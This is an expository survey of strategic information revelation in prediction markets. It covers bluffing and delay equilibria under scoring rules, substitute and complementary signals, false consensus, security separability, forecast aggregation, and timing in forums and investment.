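She cannot always bluff either. If she did, Bob would learn nothing from a report of 50%. With heads, he would put the probability at 50%, the chance that her coin is heads too. Alice would then lose more by raising the forecast with tails than she could earn by correcting Bob. So she must bluff just often enough to earn the same from bluffing as from honesty.

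With fair coins, when Alice holds tails, she is truthful with probability 2/3 and acts as if she had heads with probability 1/3. After a report of 50%, her coin is therefore heads with probability 3/4, so Bob moves the forecast to 75% if he holds heads and to 0% if he holds tails.

- If she is truthful, she moves the forecast from 25% to 0% and earns log(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits.
- If she bluffs, she moves it from 25% to 50% and loses 0.585. Half the time Bob holds heads and moves the forecast to 75%, and she earns 2 bits by correcting it to 0%. On average she gains 1 − 0.585 = 0.415.

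If she holds heads, she also expects 0.415, partly from her first trade and partly from raising Bob's 75% to 100%. This is more than the 0.311 she would average if she were always honest and Bob knew it.

For coins that land heads with probability p, the probability that Alice is truthful is

t = 1 + p / [(1 − (1 − p)^(−1/p)) (1 − p)].

Alice bluffs with a probability of about 6% when p is 0.1 and about 76% when p is 0.9. When heads is common, Bob has good reason to believe a claim of heads, so Alice can bluff more often.

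Alice would earn more by staying silent (0.500 bits) than by bluffing, but the restriction forbids her to leave the forecast at 25%. Bluffing earns her less for two reasons. Her reports give Bob some information about her coin, which makes his own coin more valuable. Her reports of 50% also set the forecast too high, because she bluffs so often that they justify a forecast of only 37.5%. If she could bluff equally often but report 37.5%, she would earn 0.445 bits.

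Gao and colleagues' theorem does not formally cover this market, because one coin makes no difference once the other is known to be tails. Even so, we can use their formula for Bob's reactions to check that silence is an equilibrium. If Alice moves the forecast to r, Bob answers with 3r/(1 + 2r) if he holds heads and with 0% if he holds tails. Whichever side her own coin shows, her expected profit is then

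½ log[16(1 − r)(1 + 2r)/9].

This is highest at r = 25%, where it equals 0.5, so she leaves the forecast unchanged. If she bluffed by reporting r = 50%, Bob would answer with 75% and she would earn 0.415.

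## Many traders: immediate revelation, full delay and the cases between

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol trade in the order Alice, Bob, Carol, Alice, Bob, under the log score. Each holds a reading from an instrument that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If Alice reports at once, she earns 0.278 bits. If she waits for her second turn while Bob and Carol report, she earns only 0.133 bits, because hers is then the third reading to arrive.

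Suppose instead that each trader has seen a different one of three fair coins, and the market forecasts whether all three landed heads. Revealing the first coin earns a trader 0.138 bits on average, the second 0.156 and the third 0.250, so everyone would like to go last. The trading order limits how long each trader can wait.

| Trade | Trader | Market on the readings | Market on the coins |
|---|---|---|---|
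| 1 | Alice | Reveals, earns 0.278 | Reveals nothing |
| 2 | Bob | Reveals, earns 0.182 | Reveals nothing |
| 3 | Carol | Reveals, earns 0.133 | Reveals, earns 0.138 |
| 4 | Alice | Has nothing to add | Reveals, earns 0.156 |
| 5 | Bob | Has nothing to add | Reveals, earns 0.250 |

In the coin market, Carol has only one turn and must use it. Alice can wait for Carol but not for Bob, who has the last trade. The forecast includes everyone's information after three trades in the readings market, but only after five in the coin market.

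### Four theorems

Chen and Waggoner prove that these two patterns are general. In their model, any finite number of traders take turns in a fixed order that everyone knows, and the market opens at the prior. They assume distinguishability, meaning that different signals always lead to different beliefs, so that other traders can decode a truthful report. (The coin market is only an illustration, because the other coins no longer matter after one tails.)

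In an all-rush equilibrium, with traders ordered by their first turns, each trader reveals everything before the next trader's first turn, and the last trader does so before the market closes. In an all-delay equilibrium, with traders ordered by their final turns, each trader after the first reveals nothing until the previous trader has taken her final turn.

- If the signals are strict strong substitutes, every Bayes-Nash equilibrium is all-rush, for any set of traders and any trading order.
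- If the signals are not strong substitutes, there is a trading order for which no perfect Bayesian equilibrium is all-rush.
- If the signals are strict strong complements, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is all-delay, for any set of traders and any trading order.
- If the signals are not strong complements, there is a set of traders and a trading order for which no perfect Bayesian equilibrium is all-delay.

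Revealing "as late as possible" can mean revealing before one's last turn. Suppose the order is Alice, Bob, Alice, Bob and the signals are complements. Bob has the final trade, so he reveals nothing on his first turn. Alice can then reveal her signal on either of her turns, because she learns nothing from Bob in between. In the committee market from the previous section, Alice earned 0.147 bits and Bob 0.119 when she had the last trade. Adding Bob's final trade swaps their profits. If the signals are substitutes, Alice reveals at once, and Bob can reveal on either of his turns.

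The second and fourth theorems show only that a problem arises under some trading order. They could not cover every order, because traders with one turn each always report truthfully, whatever their signals. Both proofs use the order Alice, Bob, Alice. If some partial disclosure leaves Bob with less to gain than full disclosure does, Alice prefers the partial disclosure, so the equilibrium cannot be all-rush. The two tests of the machine part are an example under the quadratic score.

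### Working backwards with substitutes

The proof for substitutes starts from the end of the market, where each trader's final report is truthful. Take an earlier turn of Alice's and suppose that all later reports are truthful. Let S be the signals that are already public, and let O be the signals that others will reveal before Alice's next turn. If she reveals only a garbling A′ now and the rest on her next turn, she expects to earn

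[V(S,A′) − V(S)] + [V(S,A,O) − V(S,A′,O)].

If she reveals everything now, she earns V(S,A) − V(S) and has nothing to add later. Revealing everything is therefore better by

[V(S,A) − V(S,A′)] − [V(S,A,O) − V(S,A′,O)].

Both brackets give the value of what she would hold back, the first before the others have spoken and the second after. For strict substitutes the first is larger, so she reveals everything now. In the market on the three readings, a trader who considers saying nothing on trade 1 compares 0.278 with 0.133. The same argument then applies to each earlier turn, back to the start of the market.

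Alice earns her profit from honesty in one trade and can then stop trading, so her profit does not depend on how the others respond. Bob therefore cannot deter her with a threat, so the result covers every Bayes-Nash equilibrium, including those that rest on empty threats.

### Why the proof for complements is harder

A trader who waits depends on others to speak. Suppose Alice planned to reveal A′ now but considers saying nothing instead. She would give up V(S,A′) − V(S) on this trade. If the others still reveal O, she earns an extra V(S,A′,O) − V(S,O) on her next turn. For complements, this later gain is larger than the loss because A′ adds more value once O is known.

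But Bob might threaten to withhold his signal unless Alice speaks first. Chen and Waggoner therefore consider only perfect Bayesian equilibria, which exclude such empty threats. Working backwards, they show that the traders whose final turns come before Alice's next turn will reveal their signals even if she waits.

The proofs require somewhat more than the paper's 2017 definitions provide. The definition of strong complements compares knowing part of A with knowing all of it, while the argument for waiting compares knowing part of A with knowing nothing. A hint about A could lower the value of B even if knowing all of A raises it, and Alice would then want to give the hint. In longer markets, Bob might also answer a partial report with one of his own, which the definitions do not cover.

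The arguments work if learning more about one trader's signal always raises the value of another's or always lowers it, whatever parts of the signals are already public. Conditionally independent signals satisfy this under the log score. Unconditionally independent signals satisfy it under both the log and the quadratic score, because the proof from joint convexity applies to any two levels of partial knowledge.

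### A race to be last

The theorem on complements describes what an equilibrium must look like but does not show that one exists. Gao and colleagues had already proved both the equilibrium's form and its existence in 2013 for independent signals and the log score, with any finite number of traders and trades.

The trading order divides into segments, each ending with some trader's final turn. In the order Alice, Bob, Carol, Alice, Bob, the first three trades are Carol's segment, the fourth is Alice's and the fifth is Bob's. A trader leaves the forecast unchanged before her own segment and has revealed everything she knows by the end of it. If she has several turns in her segment, she can choose when to reveal her information, because nobody else reveals anything then. The equilibria differ only in these choices and in how traders would react to moves that nobody makes.

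The proof starts with the trader who has the last turn. As in the proof for conditionally independent signals, we treat everyone who trades between her last two turns as a single trader, Bob. By the three-trade result, she reveals nothing on the earlier of those two turns. We can then delete that turn and apply the same argument to her previous one. Once only her last turn remains, we move on to the trader who finishes second to last.

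The best equilibrium in this family for an organiser who wants information early has each trader reveal her signal at the start of her segment, and the worst has her wait until the end of it. Even in the best equilibrium, if Alice and Bob alternate for a hundred trades, one of them reveals nothing until the last trade.

Gao and colleagues also consider traders who choose when to trade. If three traders can choose among ten time slots, the results suggest that nobody reveals anything in the first seven. What happens in the last three depends on how the market handles several trades in the same slot, a question they leave open.

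### Markets with no fixed end

All these arguments work backwards from a last trade. Many real markets have no last trade that everyone can foresee, because a trader can usually trade again before the close. Chen and colleagues therefore study a market that could continue forever, again under the log score. If signals are independent and each trader's signal always affects the correct forecast, no equilibrium reveals all the information within a finite number of trades.

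To see why, suppose such an equilibrium existed, with Alice making the second-to-last report and Bob making the last. Both reports would have to be truthful. But Alice would then gain by misleading Bob and correcting him on a later turn, as in the committee market, so she would not report truthfully.

Under the theorem, the forecast could still come ever closer to the correct value without reaching it. Gao and colleagues cite 2012 work by Michael Ostrovsky that gives a condition under which the forecast converges to the correct value in every equilibrium. When they wrote, nobody had shown that such markets always have an equilibrium.

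When signals are conditionally independent, every trader still reports truthfully on their first turn even if trading has no fixed end. No other equilibrium reveals all the traders' information in finitely many trades.

### Revealing part of a signal

Between the two extremes are signals for which neither full disclosure nor silence is best. Gao and colleagues study the three-trade market under the log score when signals are neither conditionally nor unconditionally independent. If Alice's signal has two values, they find only three strategies that she could use in an equilibrium:

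- She reveals everything on her first turn.
- She reveals nothing until her last turn.
- With one value of her signal she always makes the same report r. With the other, she sometimes reports r and sometimes reports her true belief.

They conjecture that there is always an equilibrium in which she uses one of these. They prove it only for some signals for which honesty is an equilibrium. In their example of such a case, the event has a prior probability of 45%. Alice's signal moves her estimate to about 31% or 71%, and Bob's moves his to 25% or 58%. We calculate from their numbers that Alice earns 0.112 bits by reporting at once and 0.092 by waiting.

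The machine part gives a simple example of the mixed strategy. Suppose the part is sound with probability 85%, Alice and Bob each have the result of a test that is right 80% of the time, and the market uses the quadratic score. A pass would raise Alice's estimate that the part is sound to 95.8%, and a fail would lower it to 58.6%.

Because the tests are conditionally independent, Bob's expected profit depends only on the public forecast when his turn comes. He earns 0.086 on average if the forecast is 58.6%, 0.028 if it is 85%, and 0.003 if it is 95.8%. Alice's first report splits the forecast of 85% into several possible forecasts, which must average back to 85%. She and Bob share a fixed total profit, so she wants the split that gives Bob the lowest average profit.

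We can solve this by graphing Bob's profit against the public forecast. If the curve bends upwards everywhere, any split raises his average profit, so Alice should reveal nothing. If it bends downwards everywhere, she should reveal everything, because that splits the forecast as widely as her signal allows. Here the curve bends downwards at moderate forecasts and upwards close to certainty, and the best split moves the forecast to either 58.6% or about 92%.

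Alice can produce this split with the mixed strategy. If her test was a pass, she reports 92%. If it was a fail, she reports 58.6% about 70% of the time and 92% the other 30%. Bob knows that some reports of 92% follow a fail, so the forecast is 92% rather than 95.8%.

| What Alice reveals first | Forecast when Bob trades | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 58.6% or 95.8% | 0.0284 | 0.0272 |
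| Every pass, and 70% of fails openly | 58.6% or 92% | 0.0294 | 0.0262 |
| Nothing | 85% | 0.0272 | 0.0284 |

The "pass" in the middle row is only a claim, since Alice also reports "pass" when she hides a fail. When she holds a fail, she expects a profit of about 0.070 whether she admits it or hides it, so she has no reason to stop mixing the two. The gain over full disclosure is only about 4% of her profit, but it rules out an equilibrium in which she is always honest.

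### Computing the best first report

With more signals, the graph has too many dimensions to draw, and finding the best disclosure becomes a computational problem. In *Optimizing Bayesian Information Revelation Strategy in Prediction Markets*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) solve a version in which Alice announces her strategy in advance and must keep to it. They justify this assumption by supposing that the game is repeated, so other traders eventually learn how to interpret her reports.

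They prove that Alice never needs more different announcements than she has possible signals. If her signal has two values, two announcements are enough, as in the machine example. They also give an algorithm that finds a strategy as close to the best as we like. Its running time grows only moderately with the required accuracy, as long as the number of Alice's possible signals is fixed. In one of their numerical examples, her signal is a single bit. When the bit has one of its two values, she does best by disclosing it 82% of the time and making the announcement that goes with the other value the remaining 18%.

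Anunrojwong and colleagues simplify the algorithm by treating Alice's problem as Bayesian persuasion. Bob simply reports his belief, so the person Alice persuades is an imagined decision-maker who acts on the public forecast. We can imagine one because any expected score function G corresponds to a decision problem. Alice's first report influences the decision-maker's action, and she wants Bob's report to improve that action as little as possible.

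Each of Alice's announcements can take the form of a list of recommended actions, one to take before Bob reports and one for each signal he might reveal. Two announcements that lead to the same list can be merged without changing anyone's payoff. With two actions and two possible signals for Bob, Alice therefore needs at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 announcements.

The unknowns are the probabilities that she makes each announcement after each signal. Her payoff is a weighted sum of these probabilities, and requiring each recommended action to be the best one gives linear inequalities, so standard linear programming finds her best strategy exactly. The same calculation tests whether two signals are strong substitutes, complements or neither, by checking whether full disclosure or silence is best.

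This exact method applies when G is made of straight pieces, but the theorem linking it to the real market, where Alice announces nothing in advance, requires a smooth G. For smooth scores such as the quadratic score, Anunrojwong and colleagues restrict beliefs to a fine grid and solve a linear program on it. This is fast if Alice has few possible signals, or if Bob has few possible signals and the event has few possible outcomes.

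The method does not yet extend to longer markets. With substitutes or complements, each trader reveals all or nothing, so solving the three-trade market was nearly enough to solve every other. But when Alice reveals part of her signal, Bob may want to reveal only part of his if he has another turn. In 2020, Anunrojwong and colleagues listed even the four-trade order Alice, Bob, Alice, Bob as an open problem for such signals. They also did not know whether a fast general test for substitutes exists.

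### When the assumptions fail

The theorems rely on assumptions that few real groups of forecasters meet exactly. One is that all traders start from the same prior and therefore agree on what each signal is worth. If Alice instead starts at 40% and Bob at 60%, each expects to profit by moving the forecast back towards their own prior after the other has moved it away. Their expected profits then no longer add up to a fixed total, so Alice does not necessarily gain by making Bob's signal worth less.

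Risk aversion undermines the first step of the backward argument. A bolder report increases both the possible gain and the possible loss, so a risk-averse trader moves the forecast only part of the way to her belief, even on her last turn. Gao and colleagues mention a 2010 result by Iyer, Johari and Moallemi that gives a condition for risk-averse traders to reveal everything in the long run. The result does not establish how quickly each trader speaks.

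A known trading order matters most to traders who plan to wait. Suppose Alice holds one of the two fair coins in the three-trade market but is not sure of getting a second turn. Reporting at once earns her 0.311 bits. Saying nothing on her first turn earns her 0.5 bits if she gets a second turn and nothing otherwise, so waiting is the better of these two plans only if the chance of a second turn is above 62%. If the signals were substitutes, this uncertainty would give her one more reason to report early.

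A cost of delay has the same effect. If Alice keeps only a fraction of any later profit, she should wait to trade on her coin only if that fraction is above 62%. Chen and colleagues note that traders may discount later profits because they do not know how long their information will stay private. A theory that ignores such costs will therefore predict too much waiting when signals are complements.

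Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu point out in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* that traders who compete to be first may use up all the social benefit of the market. Equilibria in which every trader rushes are best for an organiser who cares only about speed, but they may not be best for everyone if traders spend heavily to get information slightly sooner than their rivals.

The organiser must also learn the outcome to pay the traders. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2023) relaxes this requirement for conditionally independent signals, using a mechanism that rewards truthful reports from many people even if nobody ever observes the outcome.

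Distinguishability is harder to do without. When it fails, as it does for fair XOR bits, traders can report their beliefs honestly and still reveal nothing to each other.

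## When honest reports reveal nothing

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold an independent random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an event happens if the bits differ. Both want to know whether it happens, and they aren't competing for money. If they tell each other only their probabilities, both say 50% whichever bits they hold, so neither learns anything, no matter how many rounds they repeat. If they told each other their bits, they would know the answer at once.

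Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on, the beliefs must be equal. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that two such people who take turns stating their beliefs always agree after finitely many statements, but the belief they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly. One of their examples has the same structure as the XOR bits.

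They also proved that such failures are rare. For almost every prior, the exchange leads to the pooled belief in one step. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 51% instead of 50%. Alice then says 49% if she holds a 1 and 51% if she holds a 0, so Bob can work out her bit and knows the answer. But this works only if their statements are exact. If Alice and Bob round to the nearest 5%, they both say 50% again and learn nothing.

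### Why the delay theorem does not apply

The theorem that complements lead to full delay assumes distinguishability, and fair XOR bits violate this assumption because a trader has the same belief after seeing a 0 as after seeing a 1. In the three-trade market, Alice would normally wait for Bob to reveal his signal and then make the combined forecast. Here Bob truthfully reports 50% whether his bit is 0 or 1, so Alice can't infer his bit and the forecast stays at 50% until the market closes. Nobody earns anything, although a trader who held both bits would earn 1 bit under the log score.

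With the 51% bits, Alice would earn about 0.0003 bits by reporting first and almost 1 bit by waiting for Bob's report. A tiny change in the prior therefore determines whether the answer is revealed on the last trade or never.

Kong and Schoenebeck avoid this problem in their analysis of the three-trade market by assuming that a trader who reveals a signal announces it along with the forecast. Bob's trade would earn zero whether or not he announced his bit, and if he did, Alice would collect the whole profit.

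### Securities that eventually reveal everything

A market forecast can be treated as the price of a security, a contract whose payoff depends on the true state of the world. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) asks which securities guarantee that the price ends up reflecting all the traders' information. In his model, the traders' combined information determines the payoff, and the traders take turns trading infinitely many times before the market closes.

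He calls a security non-separable if, for some prior and some price v, every trader's expected payoff is v whatever she has seen, even though the true payoff differs from v in at least one possible state. All other securities are separable. The XOR security, which pays 1 if two bits differ and 0 otherwise, is non-separable because both traders always expect a payoff of 0.5 when the bits are fair.

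A security that pays 1 if two coins both land heads is separable. Suppose that under some prior both traders always expect the same payoff v. A trader who sees tails knows that the payoff is 0, so if either coin can land tails, v must be 0. A trader who sees heads must then also expect 0, so two heads never occur and the price is already right. If neither coin can land tails, the payoff is known from the start to be 1. The same reasoning applies to every Arrow-Debreu security, which pays 1 in a single state and 0 in all others.

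Ostrovsky also gives an equivalent test, based on work by Peter DeMarzo and Costis Skiadas. For a yes-or-no event, the security is separable exactly when we can assign points to each value of each trader's signal so that the total is positive whenever the event happens and negative whenever it does not. If the event is that a majority of three voters vote yes, we can give 1 point for a yes and −1 for a no, so the security is separable. If the event is XOR, no assignment works. The totals for 0,1 and 1,0 must both be positive, and those for 0,0 and 1,1 must both be negative. But each pair uses all four point values once, so both pairs have the same sum, which cannot be both positive and negative.

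Ostrovsky proves that if a security is separable, its price converges to the pooled value in every equilibrium, for every prior and every strictly proper scoring rule. The proof considers an observer who knows the traders' strategies but sees only their forecasts. Her beliefs must eventually converge. If she remained unsure between two states with different payoffs, separability would imply that some trader could still expect to profit by correcting the forecast, and that this profit would not shrink however late the trade. That is impossible in equilibrium, because the market pays out only a limited total, so the profits left to earn must shrink towards zero.

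For a non-separable security, there is some prior and equilibrium in which everyone repeats the same uninformative forecast for ever. But under a market scoring rule, the price becomes correct for almost every prior if no trader randomises. Ostrovsky does not know whether this also holds in equilibria where traders randomise.

The theorem does not establish how quickly the price will reflect traders' information. The two-coin security is separable, yet Alice does best by hiding her coin until her last trade. An organiser who needs an accurate forecast by a deadline therefore has to know both whether the security is separable and whether the signals are substitutes.

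The guarantee also depends on what the traders know and how they treat uncertainty. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, note that a small change in traders' private information can make a separable security non-separable. In their model, traders can buy more signals in every period, and nearly all securities aggregate information once these signals are cheap enough. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separability no longer guarantees aggregation if some traders have imprecise beliefs and are averse to ambiguity (they dislike bets with unknown odds). The opening price can then affect how much information the market reveals.

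### Measuring a false consensus

Kong and Schoenebeck call an agreement like the one on XOR a false consensus and prove that it cannot arise when signals are conditionally independent. They study a protocol in which n people speak in turn, round after round. Each may announce her exact belief or only a summary, such as "high", "medium" or "low" compared with what the earlier announcements imply.

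To define consensus, we cannot just check whether people state the same number. When the two independent instruments both read "yes", for instance, their holders both say 80%, but together they would be 94.1% sure. Kong and Schoenebeck instead measure how much each person could still add. A group has reached consensus to within ε if, for every person i,

I(Xᵢ;E|H) ≤ ε,

where Xᵢ is the person's signal and H is everything anyone has announced. In a market with the log score, this means that nobody expects to earn more than ε from one more honest trade.

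If the signals are conditionally independent given the event, the information the group has not yet pooled is at most nε. The signals remain conditionally independent whatever people have announced, so they are still substitutes. The remaining signals together are therefore worth at most the sum of their separate values, each of which is at most ε.

For example, ten people who could each add at most 0.01 bits are missing at most 0.1 bits between them. Whatever their signals, people who announce their exact beliefs reach such a consensus within 2/ε rounds, which is 200 here. If the signals are conditionally independent, one round of exact beliefs pools all their information. The holders of XOR bits, by contrast, satisfy the definition with ε = 0 before anyone speaks, even though they are missing a whole bit.

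### When agreement implies accuracy

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* proves a similar result for people whose estimates are close to each other. Alice and Bob estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as next year's unemployment rate, and a and b are their estimates after talking. They agree to within ε if the average of (a − b)²/4 over all the signals they might hold is at most ε. If their signals are rectangle substitutes under squared error, then the average squared distance between either estimate and the pooled estimate is at most

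10ε^(1/3).

The result assumes honest Bayesians with a common prior, but it holds for any way of exchanging messages.

The proof divides the range of possible estimates into narrow intervals. Since Alice and Bob nearly agree, their estimates usually fall in the same interval, so Bob would learn little from hearing which interval Alice's is in. Once that interval is public, the rest of her signal can change an outsider's estimate only slightly, because her estimate lies within a narrow range. Under rectangle substitutes, the rest of her signal is worth no more to Bob than to the outsider. Her whole signal is therefore worth little to Bob, so his estimate is already close to the pooled estimate.

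An example from the paper shows that passing the ordinary two-signal test for substitutes does not guarantee that honest reports will reveal private information. Alice and Bob both see the same coin flip, and each also holds a private bit. They are predicting whether their bits differ, which has a 10% chance if the coin lands heads and a 90% chance if it lands tails. Both therefore report the same probability and agree immediately, although their bits together would give the answer. Under the quadratic score, the first signal adds 0.16 and the second adds 0.09, so the signals pass the two-signal test. They fail the stronger condition because, once the coin is public, the answer depends on the XOR of the two bits, and neither bit is useful alone.

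The guarantee weakens gradually as the condition fails by more. If it fails by at most δ on average, however the possible signals are divided up, the bound becomes 10ε^(1/3) + δ. A version for Kullback-Leibler divergence has almost the same dependence on ε and is useful for rare events, where estimates of one in a hundred and one in ten billion are close under squared error but imply very different risks.

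The bound is too loose to be useful for most real conversations. The average squared distance from the pooled estimate cannot exceed 0.25, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.000016, meaning the two estimates typically differ by less than 0.8 percentage points. The estimates would have to differ by less than about 0.006 percentage points to guarantee an average squared distance of 0.01. The theorem does rule out perfect agreement on a wrong answer, and it implies that people who are close enough to agreement will stay close. Without a condition like the theorem's, two people can nearly agree for many rounds and then suddenly disagree strongly. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves that agreement pools information under a strictly weaker condition.

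Neither of the two main results covers every case the other does. When the prior about the machine part is strong, the two tests are not substitutes under squared error, so the bound above does not apply to them. But they are conditionally independent, so Kong and Schoenebeck's result still rules out a false consensus.

### Combining forecasts without a conversation

An organiser often sees only one forecast from each expert and does not know how the experts' information overlaps. As Neyman and Roughgarden showed with their secret-sharing example, if she knows only that the signals are weak substitutes, the most she can guarantee is 1/k of the possible improvement in squared error, which she gets by copying one of the k experts at random.

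She can do better if the signals are projective substitutes. If the experts' forecasts differ a lot, averaging them cancels some of their errors. If the forecasts are similar, this condition implies that they are already fairly accurate. For large k, averaging guarantees about 1.87/k, and no method that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than 2/k − 1/k².

An organiser who also knows the prior can improve on this by extremising, which means moving the average further from the prior. Each expert stays close to the prior because she lacks the others' evidence, so their average tends to be too close to it. In Neyman and Roughgarden's example, GDP usually grows by 3% a year, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. Their average is 1.3%, and extremising lowers it further. The extremising factor with the best guarantee approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows.

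| Experts | Copy one at random (weak substitutes) | Average (projective substitutes) | Average and extremise (projective substitutes, known prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

These percentages are worst cases over every way the experts' information might overlap, so the methods may do much better in practice. The percentages fall as the number of experts grows, because there is more information to combine and the forecasts alone do not show how much of it the experts share.

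### Asking further questions

The organiser can find out what information the experts have in common by asking them about each other. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a quantity is the sum of several independent signals, each with mean zero. Every expert sees one private signal and one that all the experts see.

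Suppose the shared signal is −1 and three experts' private signals are 1, 0.5 and 1.5, so the quantity is 2. Their forecasts are 0, −0.5 and 0.5, which average 0, the same as the prior. The organiser then asks the first expert to predict the second's forecast. He knows only the shared part of it, so he answers −1. The organiser subtracts −1 from each forecast to recover the private signals, then adds these and the shared signal together to get the correct answer of 2.

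She can pay for both kinds of answer with the quadratic score. She scores the second expert's forecast against the true quantity and the first expert's prediction against the second's forecast. The second expert does best by being honest, so the first does too. Longer chains work the same way, as long as every chain of payments ends at the true quantity.

Frongillo and colleagues extend this to a model in which any group of experts may share a signal that nobody else sees. With n experts, n well-chosen questions are enough to recover the best possible forecast. If the organiser may ask only d questions, she can guarantee a fraction d/n of the possible improvement. Some questions require an expert to reason through a chain of beliefs about others' beliefs. If the organiser may ask any number of questions but must limit both the length of these chains and the number of experts each question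 involves, she can come close to the best forecast when the limit is large compared with √n.

The organiser does not need to know how the signals are distributed, but the experts do, and they must be able to reason accurately about each other. The model also assumes that the signals are independent and add up to the quantity, so it excludes XOR.

No chain of questions paid for in this way can extract fair XOR bits. Someone who holds a 0 and someone who holds a 1 both give the event a 50% chance, so they give the same answer to any question scored against the event alone. They also give the same answer to any question scored against those answers, and so on along the chain. The organiser has to ask for the bits directly and pay in another way, for instance by rewarding both people for the accuracy of the forecast made from both bits.

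## Waiting in forums, investment and financial markets

The all-rush and all-delay theorems depend on how a market scoring rule pays traders. A trader who reveals A when everyone already knows H expects to earn only the marginal value of her signal, V(H,A) − V(H).

Someone who invests her own money gets a different reward. If she watches others first and then invests well, she keeps all of V(H,A) − V(none), including the part that comes from H. Learning H can only raise this amount, whether the signals are substitutes or complements, so in both cases her only reason not to wait is what she would lose by delaying. To predict when people will speak in a forum, an industry or a stock market, we therefore need to know which of these rewards they get.

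### Forums and contests

On Yahoo! Answers, users earned points for answering each other's questions, and the asker chose a best answer, which earned its writer 10 extra points. *Designing Incentives for Online Question and Answer Forums* (Jain, Chen and Parkes, 2009) models such a forum as a game played in rounds. Each user has one piece of information and posts once, in whichever round she likes. Every answer includes what earlier answers contained, so the latest is always the best. The asker closes the question as soon as she is satisfied, and the last person to post gets the reward. If several people posted in the final round, the asker picks one of them at random.

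Users do not know how good an answer the asker needs. Her threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and v(n), the value to her of all n pieces of information. A user who posts alone after j others wins if the threshold lies between v(j) and v(j+1), which has probability

[v(j+1) − v(j)] / v(n).

Her expected reward is therefore proportional to the marginal value of her information, as it is for a trader.

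Jain and colleagues say that answers to "Where should I have lunch in Times Square?" are substitutes, because the asker can eat at only one restaurant. Their example of complements is a question about how to spend a day in Boston, where one user suggests walking the Freedom Trail and another suggests lunch at Quincy Market, which is on the trail.

Suppose there are three users. In the substitutes case, the first piece of information is worth 3 to the asker, the second 2 and the third 1. In the complements case, the first is worth 1, the second 2 and the third 3. If all three users post in the same round, each wins with probability 1/3. The table gives one user's chance of winning if she moves to a different round while the other two stay in the same one.

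| Value of successive pieces | Posts with the others | Posts a round earlier | Posts a round later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 (substitutes) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1, 2, 3 (complements) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

With substitutes, each user wants to post before the others, so everyone posts in the first round. With complements, everyone posts in the last round. Jain and colleagues prove that each case has no other pure-strategy equilibrium, for any number of users. A user who shares a round with others expects the average of the marginal values added in that round, divided by v(n). This average is highest at the start when marginal values fall, and highest at the end when they rise.

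Jain and colleagues take the function v as given and assume that every piece of information is worth the same to the asker. Chen and Waggoner's model provides a way to derive v. If the asker faces a decision and the users hold signals, v is the value of those signals for the decision. Unlike traders, forum users cannot disclose only part of their information, but this makes no difference in the two pure cases, where a trader would not want to do so.

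The result depends on the threshold as well as on v. *Designing incentives for online question-and-answer forums* (Jain, Chen and Parkes, 2014), a later version of the paper, extends it to other distributions of the threshold, as long as the chance of satisfying the asker rises or falls from one piece to the next as the marginal values do. Suppose instead that the three pieces are worth 1, 2 and 3, but many askers have low standards, so that the first piece satisfies half of them, the second another third and the third the remaining sixth. The information is complementary for the asker, but users will rush because their chances of winning are the same as in the substitutes case.

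Some evidence suggests that late answers are often chosen as best in practice. Jain and colleagues cite a study of Naver Knowledge-iN, a South Korean forum that allows more than one best answer. In the C++ programming section, askers chose the last answer as a best answer 69% of the time and the next-to-last 51% of the time. This fits the assumption that people build on earlier answers. It does not establish whether anyone delayed on purpose, since an asker who closes a question after the first good answer will also tend to choose the last one.

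Chen and Waggoner discuss a machine-learning contest, designed by Jacob Abernethy and Rafael Frongillo, in which participants take turns to improve a shared predictive model. When the contest ends, the organiser tests every version on fresh data and pays each participant the marginal value of her change, measured as the reduction in error it produced. This is a market scoring rule with a predictive model in place of the forecast, so participants whose data are substitutes should submit early and those whose data are complements should wait.

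Different beliefs may lead to the same best model, in which case the payment is not strictly proper and participants may be unable to work out what someone knew from the change she made. Neither problem affects the basic incentive, but each can stop information from passing between participants.

### Investors who wait for each other

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, study investors who do not compete, since each one's payoff depends only on her own actions and the state of the economy. Only some of them have an opportunity to invest, and opportunities are more common when the economy is healthy. Nobody can see that another person has an opportunity until that person invests, so each investment is good news for everyone still waiting.

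Ohio State University lecture notes on *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* include a version with conditionally independent signals. We can add numbers to it. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be healthy or weak. Each of two firms has an opportunity to invest with probability 80% if the economy is healthy and 20% if it is weak, independently of the other firm. Investing costs 0.7 and returns 1 if the economy is healthy and nothing if it is weak. A profit made one period later is worth 0.9 times as much.

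The two opportunities carry the same information as the two noisy instrument readings, whose holders wanted to report immediately in a market with the log score. The signals are also substitutes for the investment decision, because an outsider who could invest on these terms would gain 0.05 from learning whether one firm has an opportunity, but only another 0.032 from learning about the second firm.

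A firm with an opportunity thinks there is an 80% chance that the economy is healthy, so it expects 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 from investing now. Suppose the other firm will invest at once if it can. A firm that waits has a 68% chance of seeing the other invest. If it does, its estimate rises to 94.1% and it expects a profit of 0.241 from investing. If it sees no investment, its estimate falls to 50% and it does not invest. Waiting is therefore worth 0.68 × 0.241 = 0.164, or 0.148 after discounting. This is more than the 0.1 from investing now, so the firm waits even though the signals are substitutes.

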